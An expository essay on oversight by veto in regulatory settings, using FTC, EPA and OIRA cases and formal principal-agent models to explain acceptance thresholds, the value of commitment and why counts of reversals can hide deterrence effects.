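# Oversight by an overseer who cannot commit to overturning the agent's decisions

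## What an overseer with a veto can and cannot promise

Many institutions control the quality of work by letting a second party refuse it. A court can strike down a regulator's rule, and an auditor can decline to sign a company's accounts. Research on such arrangements comes mostly from political scientists and economists who study courts and government agencies, and it distinguishes three roles. The agent does the work and makes a decision. The overseer reviews that decision and either upholds or overturns it. The principal is the party the agent works for, who may also be the overseer. If the overseer overturns the decision, a fallback takes effect, usually whatever was in place before. The outcome depends heavily on how much the overseer likes that fallback.

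The overseer decides whether to veto only after the agent has finished. By then even mediocre work may be better than the fallback, and if it is, an overseer who considers only that choice will let the work stand. An agent who expects this has little reason to fear a threat to reject mediocre work. In a model of agencies and courts, Turner (2017), in *Working smart and hard?*, found that review can change how much effort an agency makes but sometimes has no effect on it.

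### Two overseers at work

Since 1973 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, has had a rule on sales schemes that treat a customer's silence as consent, but it covered only the kind that book-of-the-month clubs used. In October 2024 the commissioners voted 3–2 to extend the rule to every subscription in every medium and to require that cancelling be at least as easy as signing up. By statute, the FTC must publish a preliminary analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives for any amendment that will affect the economy by $100 million a year or more. The FTC had estimated that this amendment would fall below that threshold. An administrative law judge then found that it would exceed the threshold, because 106,000 businesses were affected and the cost would stay under $100 million only if each needed fewer than 23 hours of professional help at the lowest rates.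 The FTC went ahead without the preliminary analysis and published only a final one.

Trade associations and businesses sued. In July 2025, six days before businesses were due to comply, the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated (legally cancelled) the whole amended rule in *Custom Communications, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*. The judges did not write the missing analysis or draft a better rule. The fallback was the 1973 rule, a federal statute on online subscriptions and various state laws, which all remained in effect, as Mayer Brown's *Click-to-Cancelled! Eighth Circuit Vacates Federal Trade Commission's Revised Negative Option Rule* (2025) explains.

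The second overseer is the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that reviews major rules before agencies can issue them. On July 11, 2011, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent it a draft rule on ozone, a component of smog. The limit at the time was 75 parts per billion, set in 2008, and EPA had proposed lowering it to somewhere between 60 and 70 (Holleb Hotaling, 2011, *President Obama Withdraws Support of New Ozone Air Quality Standards*). On September 2, OIRA returned the draft with a letter saying that the President did not support finalizing the rule and that EPA would have to revisit the standard in 2013 anyway, with newer science (OIRA, 2011). This is largely an argument about the fallback, since keeping the limit at 75 for a while looked tolerable with a new review already on its way.

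OIRA has no formal veto, but it can delay a rule indefinitely, which has much the same effect. Turner describes its review as closely parallel to a court's. Like a court, OIRA reacts to what an agency has already done, and it can approve the action or in effect veto it. Neither body can normally produce the rule it would have preferred.

*Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson 2007) names two problems that an overseer of this kind might be there to prevent, slack and drift, and these terms are useful for reading the rest of the literature. Slack is too little effort, though not necessarily from laziness, since an agency that spends its staff on one rule has fewer people for the next. Drift is a decision that serves the agent's aims instead of the principal's, perhaps because an industry has captured the agency or because officials are thinking of their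 next job. The FTC's missing analysis looks more like slack, and the judges were clear that they saw no bad faith. The businesses also complained that the rule reached further than Congress had allowed, which would be drift, but the court didn't need to decide that and left it open.

Whether a decision counts as drift depends on who the principal is. EPA wanted a stricter ozone limit than the President did, which is drift if the President is the principal. But Congress had forbidden EPA to consider costs when setting such limits, a point conceded in the return letter, so the case for calling it drift is much weaker if Congress is the principal.

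### The agent moves first

In an ordinary contract, the principal sets the terms first. An employer offers a wage and a bonus for good work, the employee decides how hard to work, and the employer then pays what the contract requires. Once the work is done, the employer might well prefer to keep the bonus, but it can't because the employee could sue. Because the terms are fixed before the work begins, they can influence how hard the employee works.

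Under oversight by veto, the agency writes its rule before the court or OIRA judges it, which reverses the order in the standard contracting model. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson point to this reversal as the source of a problem that the standard model doesn't have. Their overseer would like to threaten to reject rules that it will in fact accept when they arrive. It also has a cruder tool than an employer, because it can only accept or reject a rule, while an employer can raise pay a little for each improvement in quality.

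The overseer cannot commit, meaning that it cannot bind itself in advance to an action it would not want to take when the time comes. It can therefore influence the agent only through credible threats, which are threats that would be in its interest to carry out once the work is finished. Sincerity does not make a threat credible. An overseer may fully intend in January to reject sloppy work, and still find in June that rejecting the sloppy work it received would leave it worse off.

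### A careless report

Suppose an agent writes a report for an overseer. A careful report is worth 9 to the overseer, a careless one 4, and no report at all 3. The agent gets 5 if the overseer accepts the report and nothing if it doesn't, and taking care costs the agent 4. The overseer can see which kind of report it has received. That gives four possible endings:

| The agent writes | The overseer | Worth to the overseer | Worth to the agent |
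|---|---|---|---|
| a careful report | accepts | 9 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| a careful report | rejects | 3 | −4 |
| a careless report | accepts | 4 | 5 |
| a careless report | rejects | 3 | 0 |

Suppose first that the overseer can commit to rejecting careless work. The agent then gets a payoff of 1 for a careful, accepted report and 0 for a careless, rejected one, so it takes care. The overseer gets 9. Because it never has to reject anything, the commitment does not lower its payoff.

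If the overseer announces that it will reject careless work but cannot commit to doing so, the agent hands in a careless report anyway. Before starting, the agent works out that the overseer will accept the report, because accepting gives the overseer 4 and rejecting gives it 3. The agent ends up with 5 instead of 1, and the overseer with 4 instead of 9. The overseer loses 5 because it could not commit to a rejection that would have left it 1 worse off than accepting.

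If the agent believed the announcement, it would take care, the overseer would accept, and nobody would ever test the threat. Neither side would have a reason to change its behaviour, given what it expected of the other. This is why the formal models use a stricter standard, perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which has two parts. First, each party's choice must be the best one for it at the moment of choosing, including at moments that never arrive. An overseer's plan to reject a careless report fails that test even if no careless report ever turns up, because the overseer would abandon the plan if one did. Second, each party's beliefs about behaviour it can't see must be correct. If the overseer had to decide without seeing the report, care could not affect the decision, so the agent would never take any. The overseer would have to believe that the report was careless, and would accept it anyway,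 because accepting would still give it 4 and rejecting only 3.

The overseer accepts careless work because that work is worth 4 to it and the fallback is worth only 3. If the fallback were worth 5, the overseer would willingly reject careless work, even with no more power to commit than before. The agent would know this and take care, and the overseer would get 9. The lowest quality of work that an overseer prefers to its fallback is its acceptance threshold, which the formal models calculate exactly. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson make the same point by comparison with elections. If the challenger is just like the incumbent, voters lose nothing by switching, so they can hold the incumbent to as strict a standard as they like, but a court reviewing a rule rarely has an equally good rule to replace it.

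The agent in the example never does work that the overseer will overturn. The same is true of the agency in Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model, because effort on a rule that will be overturned is wasted. In practice, however, the FTC and EPA both spent years on rules that then failed. The simplest models must leave out something that explains this, most plausibly that agencies misjudge their overseers. A count of reversals is also a poor measure of whether oversight works, because a perfectly effective threat of reversal would result in none.

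### A court that took back its veto

The clearest real instance of the problem may be *State of North Carolina v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2008), in which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed an EPA rule on air pollution called the Clean Air Interstate Rule. In July 2008 the judges found "more than several fatal flaws in the rule" and vacated all of it. EPA asked them to reconsider, and in December they left the rule in force while EPA repaired it. They still thought the rule was flawed, but they had become convinced that it would protect the air better, for the time being, than no rule. In the terms of the example, keeping the rule was worth 4 to them and vacating it was worth 3.

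Some of the parties asked for at least a deadline. The judges declined to set one, though they reminded EPA that they did not intend the reprieve to last indefinitely.

Lawyers call this outcome remand without vacatur, meaning the court sends the rule back for correction but doesn't cancel it. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson treat sending a rule back as equivalent to striking it down. That's reasonable for an ordinary remand, since the fallback applies in the meantime. But remand without vacatur is much closer to upholding the rule, because the rule the agency wanted stays in force despite the court's objections.

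In the D.C. Circuit's 2007 decision in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Randolph argued that an agency has no incentive to act in a reasonable time when the court sends a rule back without overturning it, because agencies treat such a ruling as an indefinite stay. An opinion in the same court's *In re Core Communications Inc* describes a case in which the court left a Federal Communications Commission order standing but asked the commission to explain its legal authority for it. The commission ignored the request, and six years later the matter was back in court. Daugirdas, in *Evaluating Remand Without Vacatur*, surveyed a decade of the D.C. Circuit's rulemaking cases of this kind and found that agencies generally respond slowly. This evidence doesn't directly confirm the model, because it concerns effort after the review, whereas the report example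 concerns effort before it. But the mechanism is the same, since the agency keeps the benefit whether or not it does the work.

Sometimes even the winners of a lawsuit don't want the court to use its veto. In a case before the D.C. Circuit (2025) about sightseeing flights over parks, the challengers wanted fewer flights, and the court had held that the government's flight plan must be set aside. The challengers and the agencies then jointly asked the court to hold off, because setting the plan aside would revive an older interim system that allowed nearly twice as many flights at two of the parks and even more at two others.

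US law comes close to making the fallback part of the decision. Before vacating a rule, courts weigh how serious its defects are against the hardship that vacating it may cause, a test that Slottje traces to a D.C. Circuit case, *Allied-Signal*. Weighing hardship lets courts compare a finished rule with the fallback and leave a poor rule in place if the fallback is bad enough.

The judges in the click-to-cancel case applied the same test and vacated the rule. They may have thought the 1973 rule a tolerable fallback, but they also gave a reason that doesn't fit the one-off example. Excusing the FTC, they wrote, "could open the door to future manipulation of the rulemaking process", since an agency could skip a step by submitting an unrealistically low cost estimate. An overseer who thinks about future agents has a reason to reject work that it would accept if this case were the last. One court's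 reasoning in one case can't settle how far this concern can substitute for real commitment.

The extent of US courts' veto is also disputed. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules, requires courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action. *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act*, a Congressional Research Service report, describes the disagreement over whether those words let a court cancel a rule. In October 2026 the federal government asked the Supreme Court to decide whether courts may cancel an unlawful rule for everyone (Supreme Court Report, *Department of Health and Human Services v. Texas Medical Association*, 2026). If the Court said no, an agency could lose in court and still keep most of its rule, which would further weaken the threat of review.

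### Three promises

An overseer may need to make promises besides the one to overturn poor work, and they fail for different reasons. The agent has reason to doubt that the overseer will overturn poor work when the fallback is worse than the work. It has reason to doubt that the overseer will check at all when checking takes a lot of effort, because an overseer who expects good work would rather skip the check. It also has reason to doubt a promise not to interfere when the overseer would have decided differently, and an agent who expects to be overruled has less reason to put effort into the decision.

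An overseer's promises to veto poor work and to accept good work can conflict. If the overseer strongly prefers the fallback, the agent will be easy to convince of the first promise but hard to convince of the second.

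## How the overseer decides whether to uphold

The example of the careless report assumed that the work was worth 4 to the overseer and the fallback 3. *Political Agency, Oversight, and Bias* (Turner, 2019) builds a model that derives such values from what each party wants and how much the agent has invested in doing the job well. With this model, we can calculate the acceptance threshold and how much the overseer loses by being unable to commit.

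### The set-up

The outcome is a point on a line. For an air-pollution rule, the line might run from very lax to very strict control. Each party has an ideal point, which is the outcome it likes best. The principal's is 0, the agent's is a and the overseer's is r. All three know these ideal points. The principal makes no move in this part of the game, but the outcome affects it.

The agent moves first and chooses its capacity, e, from 0 to 1. Capacity stands for the staff, data and testing that make results more predictable, and the agent pays for every unit. The agent then makes its decision by picking a point on the line to aim at. The overseer sees the capacity but not that point, and either upholds or overturns the decision.

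If the overseer upholds, the outcome falls around the agent's target, and how widely it scatters depends on capacity. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is V(e), which falls as e rises. If the overseer overturns, the fallback takes effect. Its outcomes centre on 0, the principal's ideal point, with a variance of F, which the agent's investment does not affect.

This is only one way to define capacity. *Organizational Capacity and Project Delays* (2023) criticizes the lack of consensus on a definition. Huber and McCarty (2004) tied capacity to the variance of outcomes, as Turner does, while other theorists have treated it as a quality that everyone values or as a feature of an agency's costs. The variance definition suits the study of oversight because an agency and a court both dislike unpredictable outcomes, even if they disagree about how strict a rule should be.

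Each party's loss from policy is the squared distance between the outcome and its ideal point. Doubling this distance quadruples the loss, so each party prefers steady outcomes to erratic ones with the same average. Only the agent bears the cost of its capacity and, if the overseer overturns its decision, a reversal penalty p, which might be embarrassment or a damaged career.

An overseer can observe capacity but not the decision itself, since a judge can read a rule without knowing what it will do. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson suggest that courts are fairly good at telling whether an agency has compiled a detailed record and answered objections, and may be much worse at judging its scientific or economic analysis. Such a judge can see that the agency was thorough without being able to tell how strict an emissions limit will be in practice. An overseer who could also judge the content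 would give the agent different incentives.

The overseer can't see the agent's target, so its verdict can't depend on the target. The agent therefore gains nothing by compromising and aims at its own ideal point, a. The overseer can work this out, so it knows the target without observing it.

### Deriving the rule

The overseer has to compare two gambles. This is easy because, by a standard identity, the average squared distance from any point equals the squared distance from that point to the mean, plus the variance.

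Suppose the fallback's outcome is equally likely to be 2 or −2, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 4. An overseer with an ideal point of −1 is either 3 or 1 away from the outcome, so the average squared distance is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. The formula gives the same answer by adding the squared distance from −1 to the mean, which is 1, to the variance of 4.

If the overseer upholds, the mean outcome is a and the variance is V(e), so its expected loss is (a − r)² + V(e). If it overturns, the mean is 0 and the variance is F, so its expected loss is r² + F. It upholds when the first loss is no larger than the second:

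(a − r)² + V(e) ≤ r² + F

Multiplying out (a − r)² gives a² − 2ar + r². The r² then appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves the rule:

**F − V(e) ≥ a² − 2ar**

The left side is the gain in steadiness, or how much less erratic the agent's outcomes are than the fallback's. Only this side depends on the agent's investment.

The right side is the overseer's loss from letting the agent choose the target. It equals (a − r)² − r², the overseer's squared distance from the agent's ideal point minus its squared distance from the fallback's average. If the agent's ideal point is farther from the overseer's than the fallback's average is, the loss is positive, and the agent's work has to be steadier than the fallback to make up for it. If the agent's ideal point is closer, the loss is negative (a gain), and the overseer will accept work that is more erratic than the fallback because it is centered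 on a better point.

The rule doesn't include what the agent could have done, the cost of capacity, or the reversal penalty. An overseer applying it to half-hearted work doesn't consider whether the agent could easily have put in twice the effort. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson have a simpler version of the same rule, in which the overseer upholds a regulation if its expected quality is at least as high as the value the overseer puts on the status quo. In their model, disagreement between the agency and the overseer means that they value the status quo differently. Turner's version separates how good the work is from whose aims it serves, which matters a great deal for determining which agents an overseer can influence.

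### The acceptance threshold

More capacity means less variance, so the left side of the rule grows as the agent invests in capacity. The acceptance threshold is the lowest capacity at which the rule holds. If the rule holds at a capacity of 0, the threshold is 0 and the overseer upholds the agent's decision at any capacity. If the rule fails even at a capacity of 1, there is no threshold and the overseer always overturns the decision.

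For example, let the overseer's ideal point be r = −1, the variance of the fallback be F = 4, and the variance of the agent's work be V(e) = 1 + 3(1 − e)². If the agent invests nothing, its outcomes have a variance of 4, the same as the fallback's. If it invests fully, the variance falls to 1. The agent puts a weight of 1 on policy, so its policy loss counts in full, and each unit of capacity lowers its payoff by 5.4. There is no reversal penalty (p = 0).

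An agent at a = −1 wants exactly what the overseer wants. For this agent, the right side of the rule is (−1)² − 2(−1)(−1) = −1. The left side is 0 if the agent invests nothing, and since 0 is greater than −1, the overseer upholds. The overseer's loss is 4 if it upholds work with no investment behind it and 5 if it overturns that work. The threshold is therefore 0, and no threat to overturn this agent's work is credible.

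An agent at 0.5 faces a stricter overseer. The right side is now 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, so the agent must reduce its variance to 2.75, which takes a capacity of about 0.24. Every agent between −2 and 0 can satisfy this overseer without investing. An agent above 1 or below −3 can't satisfy the overseer even with full capacity. Only agents between 0 and 1 or between −3 and −2 must invest to satisfy the overseer and are able to invest enough.

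The threshold also depends on the fallback:

| Variance of the fallback (F) | Threshold for an agent at −1 | Threshold for an agent at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | none: the overseer always overturns |
| 2 | 0.18 | none: the overseer always overturns |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

Down each column, the overseer becomes less demanding as the fallback gets worse. At the threshold, the overseer is indifferent between the work and the fallback, so if the fallback becomes more erratic, the work can become more erratic by the same amount before the overseer prefers to overturn it. The D.C. Circuit faced a poor fallback when it reinstated the Clean Air Interstate Rule.

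Finding a better fallback, as the table might seem to suggest, would make the overseer more demanding. But it would also make reversal less bad for the agent, which may then prefer to have its decision overturned.

### What commitment would be worth

In the earlier example with the agent at −1 and F at 4, an agent with no reason to fear reversal minimizes only its own loss, V(e) + 5.4e. This loss is smallest where the rate at which capacity reduces the variance, 6(1 − e), equals the cost of capacity per unit, 5.4. That gives e = 0.1, and the variance of the agent's work is then 3.43. Because the agent aims at the overseer's ideal point, the overseer's whole loss is also 3.43.

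Now suppose that the overseer can bind itself to overturn anything below some level of capacity that it announces in advance. An agent that ignores the announcement does best to invest nothing, since the overseer will overturn its decision anyway, and it ends up with the fallback. That costs it 1 for the distance between −1 and 0, plus 4 for the variance, or 5 in all. It will meet any demand that costs it less than 5. The most the overseer can ask for is therefore the capacity at which

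1 + 3(1 − e)² + 5.4e = 5

which is about 0.69. (More exactly it is 0.686, and a prudent overseer would ask for a shade less, so that the agent isn't merely indifferent.) At that capacity the variance is about 1.30.

| | Capacity | Overseer's loss | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer cannot commit | 0.10 | 3.43 | 3.97 |
| The overseer can commit | 0.69 | 1.30 | 5.00 |
| The overseer overturns | 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

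Commitment would reduce the overseer's loss by 2.13, or more than three-fifths, and as with the careless report, the overseer would never have to carry out its threat. The principal's loss would fall by the same amount, from 4.43 to 2.30. Both totals include an extra loss of 1 from the agent's choice of target, because the principal's ideal point is 0. Without commitment, the principal loses more from the agent's work than the 4 it would lose from the fallback, but the overseer still upholds the work because it likes the agent's target.

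A worse fallback widens the gap between an overseer who can commit and one who can't. It gives the agent more to lose from reversal, but it also makes the overseer less willing to reverse. If F rises from 4 to 5, the agent would lose 6 from reversal, and an overseer who could commit could push the agent to a capacity of about 0.92. An overseer who can't commit still gets a capacity of 0.1.

Being able to commit would help the overseer even where it already has a credible threat. The agent at 0.5 would invest only 0.1 if nobody reviewed its work, and the overseer would lose 5.68. With a threshold of 0.24, the agent raises its investment to 0.24, and the overseer's loss falls to 5.00. The overseer would lose the same amount under the fallback, because an agent that invests just enough to reach the threshold leaves it indifferent between upholding and overturning. If the overseer could commit,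 it could get this agent to invest about 0.41 and reduce its own loss to 4.31.

With some agents, the overseer gains nothing from being able to commit. An agent at 1 could also be pushed to a capacity of 0.69, but the overseer would still lose 4 from the agent's choice of target and 1.30 from the variance. The total loss of 5.30 is more than the 5 the overseer loses with the fallback, so the overseer does better by overturning this agent's work.

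### How far the comparison holds

Commitment can't hurt an overseer that knows the agent's costs. *The (No) Value of Commitment* (Hancart, 2025) gives the usual reason, which is that anyone who can commit can always commit to whatever they would have done otherwise. But an overseer that misjudges those costs can lose by committing. Suppose it asks for 0.68, believing that capacity costs the agent 5.4 per unit, when it really costs 6. Meeting the demand would cost the agent about 5.39, so it would invest nothing and accept reversal. The overseer would then have to overturn and lose 5. Without the threat, the agent would still have invested nothing, but the overseer could have upheld the work and lost only 4. An overseer unsure of the agent's costs might do better to ask for 0.5, which the agent would deliver at either cost and which would leave the overseer with a loss of 1.75.

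Hancart also looks for conditions under which commitment adds nothing. In principal-agent problems, one such condition is that the agent has a finite number of strategies and the principal's payoff doesn't jump when the principal slightly changes its best plan. This result is little help here because, for a principal to count as doing without commitment, Hancart requires only that its plan be a best reply to what the agent actually does. By that standard, the overseer in the example needs no commitment either, because an agent that invests 0.69 never tests whether the overseer would stick to its plan. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium is stricter and rules the plan out.

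In the example, commitment appears to have no downside, but this depends on the overseer seeing capacity exactly. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (Si and Zhou, 2026) studies a principal that decides whether to approve applicants using a noisy score, such as a test result. Applicants know their own quality, and the better ones find it easier to work for a high score. A principal that sets its standard after seeing the scores wants to approve as many good applicants as it can, and it ignores how the standard affects who makes an effort. It therefore sets a lower standard than it would if it could commit to one in advance, and committing would leave it at least as well off.

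In Si and Zhou's model, effort improves only appearances, so the higher standard helps by discouraging unqualified applicants, whereas in Turner's model it would help by making the work better. The drawback of a high standard carries over to Turner's model. When the score is noisy, the principal must carry out its threat and reject many good applicants whom it would have liked to approve.

In *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation*, Taylor and Yildirim (2011) explain that an ideal standard for accepting projects balances two goals: selecting good projects and giving people a reason to produce them. Once a project is finished, only the first goal remains for the evaluator. Turner's rule addresses only that goal.

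*A Theory of Conservatism* (Li, 2001) models a group choosing between two options. Each member gathers evidence privately and is tempted to leave the work to the others. The group can counter this by committing beforehand to reject the option it is inclined to favour unless the evidence strongly supports it. It will then sometimes reject an option that the evidence supports, but it accepts that loss to get better evidence. An overseer in Turner's model who could make the same kind of commitment to the agent at −1 would be better off than Li's group, because it could ask for more without ever having to turn anything down.

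## How much the agent invests, and when oversight has no effect

An agent that knows the overseer's acceptance threshold knows how much capacity it needs to get its decision accepted, but it still has to decide whether acceptance is worth that investment. In Turner's 2019 model, the agent's best choice is always one of three levels of investment.

### The agent's options

An agent that expects the overseer to uphold its decision chooses the capacity that minimizes its own loss, V(e) + 5.4e. In the running example, that capacity is 0.1. This is the agent's unconstrained investment, the amount it would choose if nobody reviewed its work. If 0.1 is enough to satisfy the overseer, the agent has no reason to invest any other amount.

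If the threshold is above 0.1, an agent that wants approval invests exactly at the threshold. Beyond 0.1, the agent loses more by investing in each further unit of capacity than it gains from steadier outcomes, so it invests only enough for the overseer to accept. The overseer is then indifferent between upholding and overturning, but in equilibrium it must uphold. If it overturned, the agent would want to exceed the threshold by the smallest possible amount, but no smallest amount exists because the agent could always halve any excess.

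An agent that expects reversal invests nothing and loses a² + F, plus the reversal penalty if there is one.

The most the agent would invest to escape reversal, which is also the most that an overseer able to commit could demand of it, is the capacity at which

V(e) + 5.4e = a² + F

With the example's numbers, this gives e = 0.1 + √(0.01 + a²/3). An agent at 0.75 would go up to about 0.54, further than the agent at 0.5, because the fallback centres on 0, which is farther from what the agent at 0.75 wants.

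So the agent compares the threshold with two numbers. If the threshold is no higher than its unconstrained investment, it invests the unconstrained amount. If the threshold is higher than that but no higher than the most it would pay, it invests exactly at the threshold. Otherwise it invests nothing. (The first of these conditions takes for granted that the agent prefers its own work to the fallback. That is true here because even work with no investment behind it is no more erratic than the fallback.)

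### From deference to scepticism

Turner distinguishes three regimes by what the overseer does. Under perfect deference, the overseer upholds the agent's decision however much the agent invests, so the agent invests only for its own reasons. Under conditional deference, the overseer upholds the decision only if the agent invests enough, and the agent may invest exactly the threshold amount. Under perfect scepticism, the overseer overturns the decision however much the agent invests, so the agent invests nothing.

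With the overseer at −1 and F at 4, agents between −2 and 0 enjoy perfect deference, agents between 0 and 1 face conditional deference, and agents above 1 face perfect scepticism. Investment changes as follows as the agent's ideal point moves up the line from −1:

| Agent's ideal point (a) | Threshold | Most the agent would invest | What it invests | The overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.10 | upholds |
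| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.10 | upholds |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.24 | upholds |
| 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.44 | upholds |
| 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0 | overturns |
| 1.25 | none | 0.83 | 0 | overturns |

Even under conditional deference, review may have no effect on the agent. The overseer can credibly threaten to overturn the agent at 0.1, since it would overturn work with no capacity behind it. But this agent would invest 0.10 even without review, which is more than the 0.04 it needs to avoid being overturned. Review has no effect on any agent from −1 up to about 0.25, where the threshold reaches 0.1.

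For agents between about 0.25 and 0.89, the overseer's threshold determines the investment. Meeting it raises the total loss of the agent at 0.75 from 3.97 to 4.32, but the agent still does so because its loss under the fallback would be 4.56. An agent at 0.89 invests about 0.62, more than six times what it would choose for itself. For an agent at 0.90, the overseer requires 0.64 but the agent is willing to invest only up to 0.63, so it invests nothing. The exact figures depend on the example, but the sudden drop does not, because investing less than the threshold gains the agent nothing once meeting it would be worse than the fallback.

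### Asking too little and asking too much

Review doesn't raise effort at either end of the table. At the lower end, either the overseer's threat isn't credible or the overseer demands no more than the agent would do anyway, so effort is the same as without review. At the upper end, the overseer demands so much that the agent gives up, so review lowers effort. An agent at 0.95 would invest 0.1 without review but invests nothing with it.

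A more demanding overseer might get the agent at −1 to invest more, but the agent at 0.95 needs a less demanding one. If the overseer were at −0.8 instead of −1, the threshold for that agent would be 0.56, and the agent would meet it.

The overseer can be better off with a veto even when the agent puts in less effort. Without a veto over the agent at 0.95, the overseer at −1 would lose 7.23, mostly because it dislikes that agent's target. With a veto, it overturns the decision and loses 5, even though the threat of the veto does not improve the quality of the agent's work.

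The overseer and this agent can't reach a compromise, because the overseer won't accept less than 0.74 and the agent won't go above 0.66. Even an overseer who could commit to a lower standard wouldn't want to, since accepting this agent's work at 0.66 would leave the overseer 5.15 worse off.

### When a veto makes the agent careless

In Turner's earlier model (2017), the agency has a simpler choice, between high and low effort. High effort makes outcomes land closer to whatever target the agency later sets. Turner treats this effort as an investment in what Carpenter (2001) calls programmatic capacity, the ability to carry out a policy once it exists. After choosing its effort, the agency learns the circumstances it is regulating and sets its target. The court then reviews the agency's effort and upholds or overturns the agency's decision.

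In this model, review affects the agency's effort when that effort determines whether the court defers. Turner found that review can then strengthen the agency's incentive to make an effort or, less intuitively, weaken it. This can happen even when there is no danger of the agency subverting the policy it is supposed to carry out.

A court that upholds only careful work can make an agency less careful. One way it can do this is by changing what happens when the agency is careless. Without review, the agency's careless work takes effect, but with review, the fallback takes effect instead. Review therefore strengthens the agency's incentive to be careful if the agency likes the fallback less than its own careless work, and weakens that incentive if the agency likes the fallback more.

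The running example illustrates the first case if the agent at 0.75 must choose between capacities of 0 and 0.5. The effort needed for 0.5 adds 2.7 to the agent's loss but cuts the variance from 4 to 1.75, for a total loss of 4.45. Its loss without effort is 4, so it makes none when there is no review. Under review, the overseer would overturn work done without effort, and the fallback would give the agent a loss of 4.56, so it makes the effort.

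In the opposite case, a veto makes the agent stop taking care. For example, an agent at 0.5 can do careless work with a variance of 6 or careful work with a variance of 2. The effort of being careful adds 3 to the agent's loss. Without review, the agent is careful, because it then loses 5 rather than 6. If the overseer at −1 has a veto, it upholds careful work but overturns careless work and restores the old policy. The agent loses only 4.25 under the old policy, less than the 5 it would lose by being careful, so it does careless work.

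The overseer is worse off too. It loses 5 with the veto, compared with 4.25 from the careful work it got without one. This can't happen in the main example, where the agent's worst work is no more erratic than the fallback. It is a risk when an agency takes on something new that it could make considerably worse than the existing arrangement.

### What a count of reversals can hide

In the running example, the overseer upholds every decision made by the agents at −1 and 0.75, so their records are identical. Abolishing review would change nothing for the first agent but would cut the second agent's investment from 0.44 to 0.10. That cut measures the deterrence effect, the part of an agent's effort that it makes only to avoid reversal, and it can't be inferred from the verdicts alone.

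*The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (Weingast and Moran, 1982) raises the same difficulty about the US Congress and the FTC. If Congress controlled agencies effectively, it would seldom need to hold hearings on them or investigate them, because the better the threat of punishment works, the less often Congress has to carry it out. Other scholars had noticed that hearings and investigations were rare and concluded that agencies did much as they pleased.

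OIRA's record is ambiguous in the same way. Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*, which compiles official counts, lists about 4,360 reviews from January 2017 to January 2026 and no returned rules. Judging from these counts alone, OIRA's review could be a formality or something agencies dread.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking*, OIRA reviewed more than 4,000 rules from 1994 through 2000 and returned seven. Its administrators at the time regarded a return letter as a failure of collaboration. John Graham, who took over in July 2001, called such letters the office's "ultimate weapon", and OIRA returned 21 rules in his first eight months. In the almost six years that followed, it returned only seven more, though it reviewed about as many rules each month. OIRA officials said that agencies had begun to submit better work.

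If the officials were right, returns were rare before 2001 and after early 2002 for different reasons, which counting returns could not have revealed. A burst of reversals followed by very few is roughly what one would expect when agents have to discover a new overseer's threshold, whereas Turner's agent knows it from the start. However, the officials were assessing their own policy. Agencies had also begun showing OIRA their drafts earlier, so some objections that would once have led to a return probably came up before the formal review. Graham encouraged this, saying that agencies were "rolling the dice" if they waited until the last minute.

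Whether the threat of a return raises an agency's effort may also depend on the reason for the return. OIRA can return a rule because its analysis is inadequate or because it conflicts with the President's priorities. An agency can improve its analysis by working harder, but extra work may not resolve a conflict with the President's priorities. The letters of 2001 and 2002 mostly criticized agencies' analysis, so the threat of receiving one could plausibly raise effort.

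Unlike the overseer in the model, OIRA can also get a rule changed during the review. About five in six of the reviews that Ballotpedia lists ended with a changed rule. Many of those changes may be trivial, and agencies make some of them on their own initiative. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, looked closely at 85 rules that had been changed, withdrawn or returned in the year from July 2001, and found that OIRA had significantly affected at least 25.

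Agencies withdrew another 360 or so rules between 2017 and January 2026. Nearly half of those withdrawals came in January of 2017, 2021 and 2025, when the presidency changed hands. The rules withdrawn in those months had probably been acceptable to the previous overseer, for whom the agencies wrote them.

Agents that give up can also leave no reversals on record. In the model, they still submit something for the overseer to overturn, but a real agency can choose not to write the rule. The Congressional Research Service notes that some agencies don't propose provisions they expect OIRA to dislike. A record with no reversals could therefore mean that the overseer accepts everything, gets good work by threatening to reject bad work, or is so hostile that agents have stopped trying.

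### Looking for the effect elsewhere

A change of overseer can distinguish these possibilities. If the overseer at −1 in the example were replaced by one at −0.5, the agent at 0.75 would cut its investment from 0.44 to 0.25, while the agent at −1 would still invest 0.1. An agent whose investment changes with the overseer is responding to oversight, even if the overseer never overturns its decisions.

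Weingast and Moran made a similar comparison for the FTC. They used ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal advocacy group, to measure how much the senators on the FTC's oversight subcommittee favoured consumer activism, and compared the ratings with the FTC's cases from 1964 to 1976. When the subcommittee was more activist, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a recent consumer protection law, and a smaller share under an older law that protected small businesses. After the 1976 election, the subcommittee's membership changed almost completely, and its average rating fell from 57 in 1977 to 26 in 1979. The FTC still had many proceedings under way that the previous members had encouraged. In 1979, Congress held hostile hearings and imposed the first of several sanctions on the agency. Weingast and Moran read this as a new committee reversing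 the old one's policies, rather than as Congress finally acting against an agency that had long ignored it.

The correlation is suggestive, but senators and commissioners may both have been responding to the popularity of consumer protection at the time. Congress also influences agencies' budgets and appointments, so it has much more power over them than a veto alone would give it. Which cases an agency brings also reflects its aims more than its effort.

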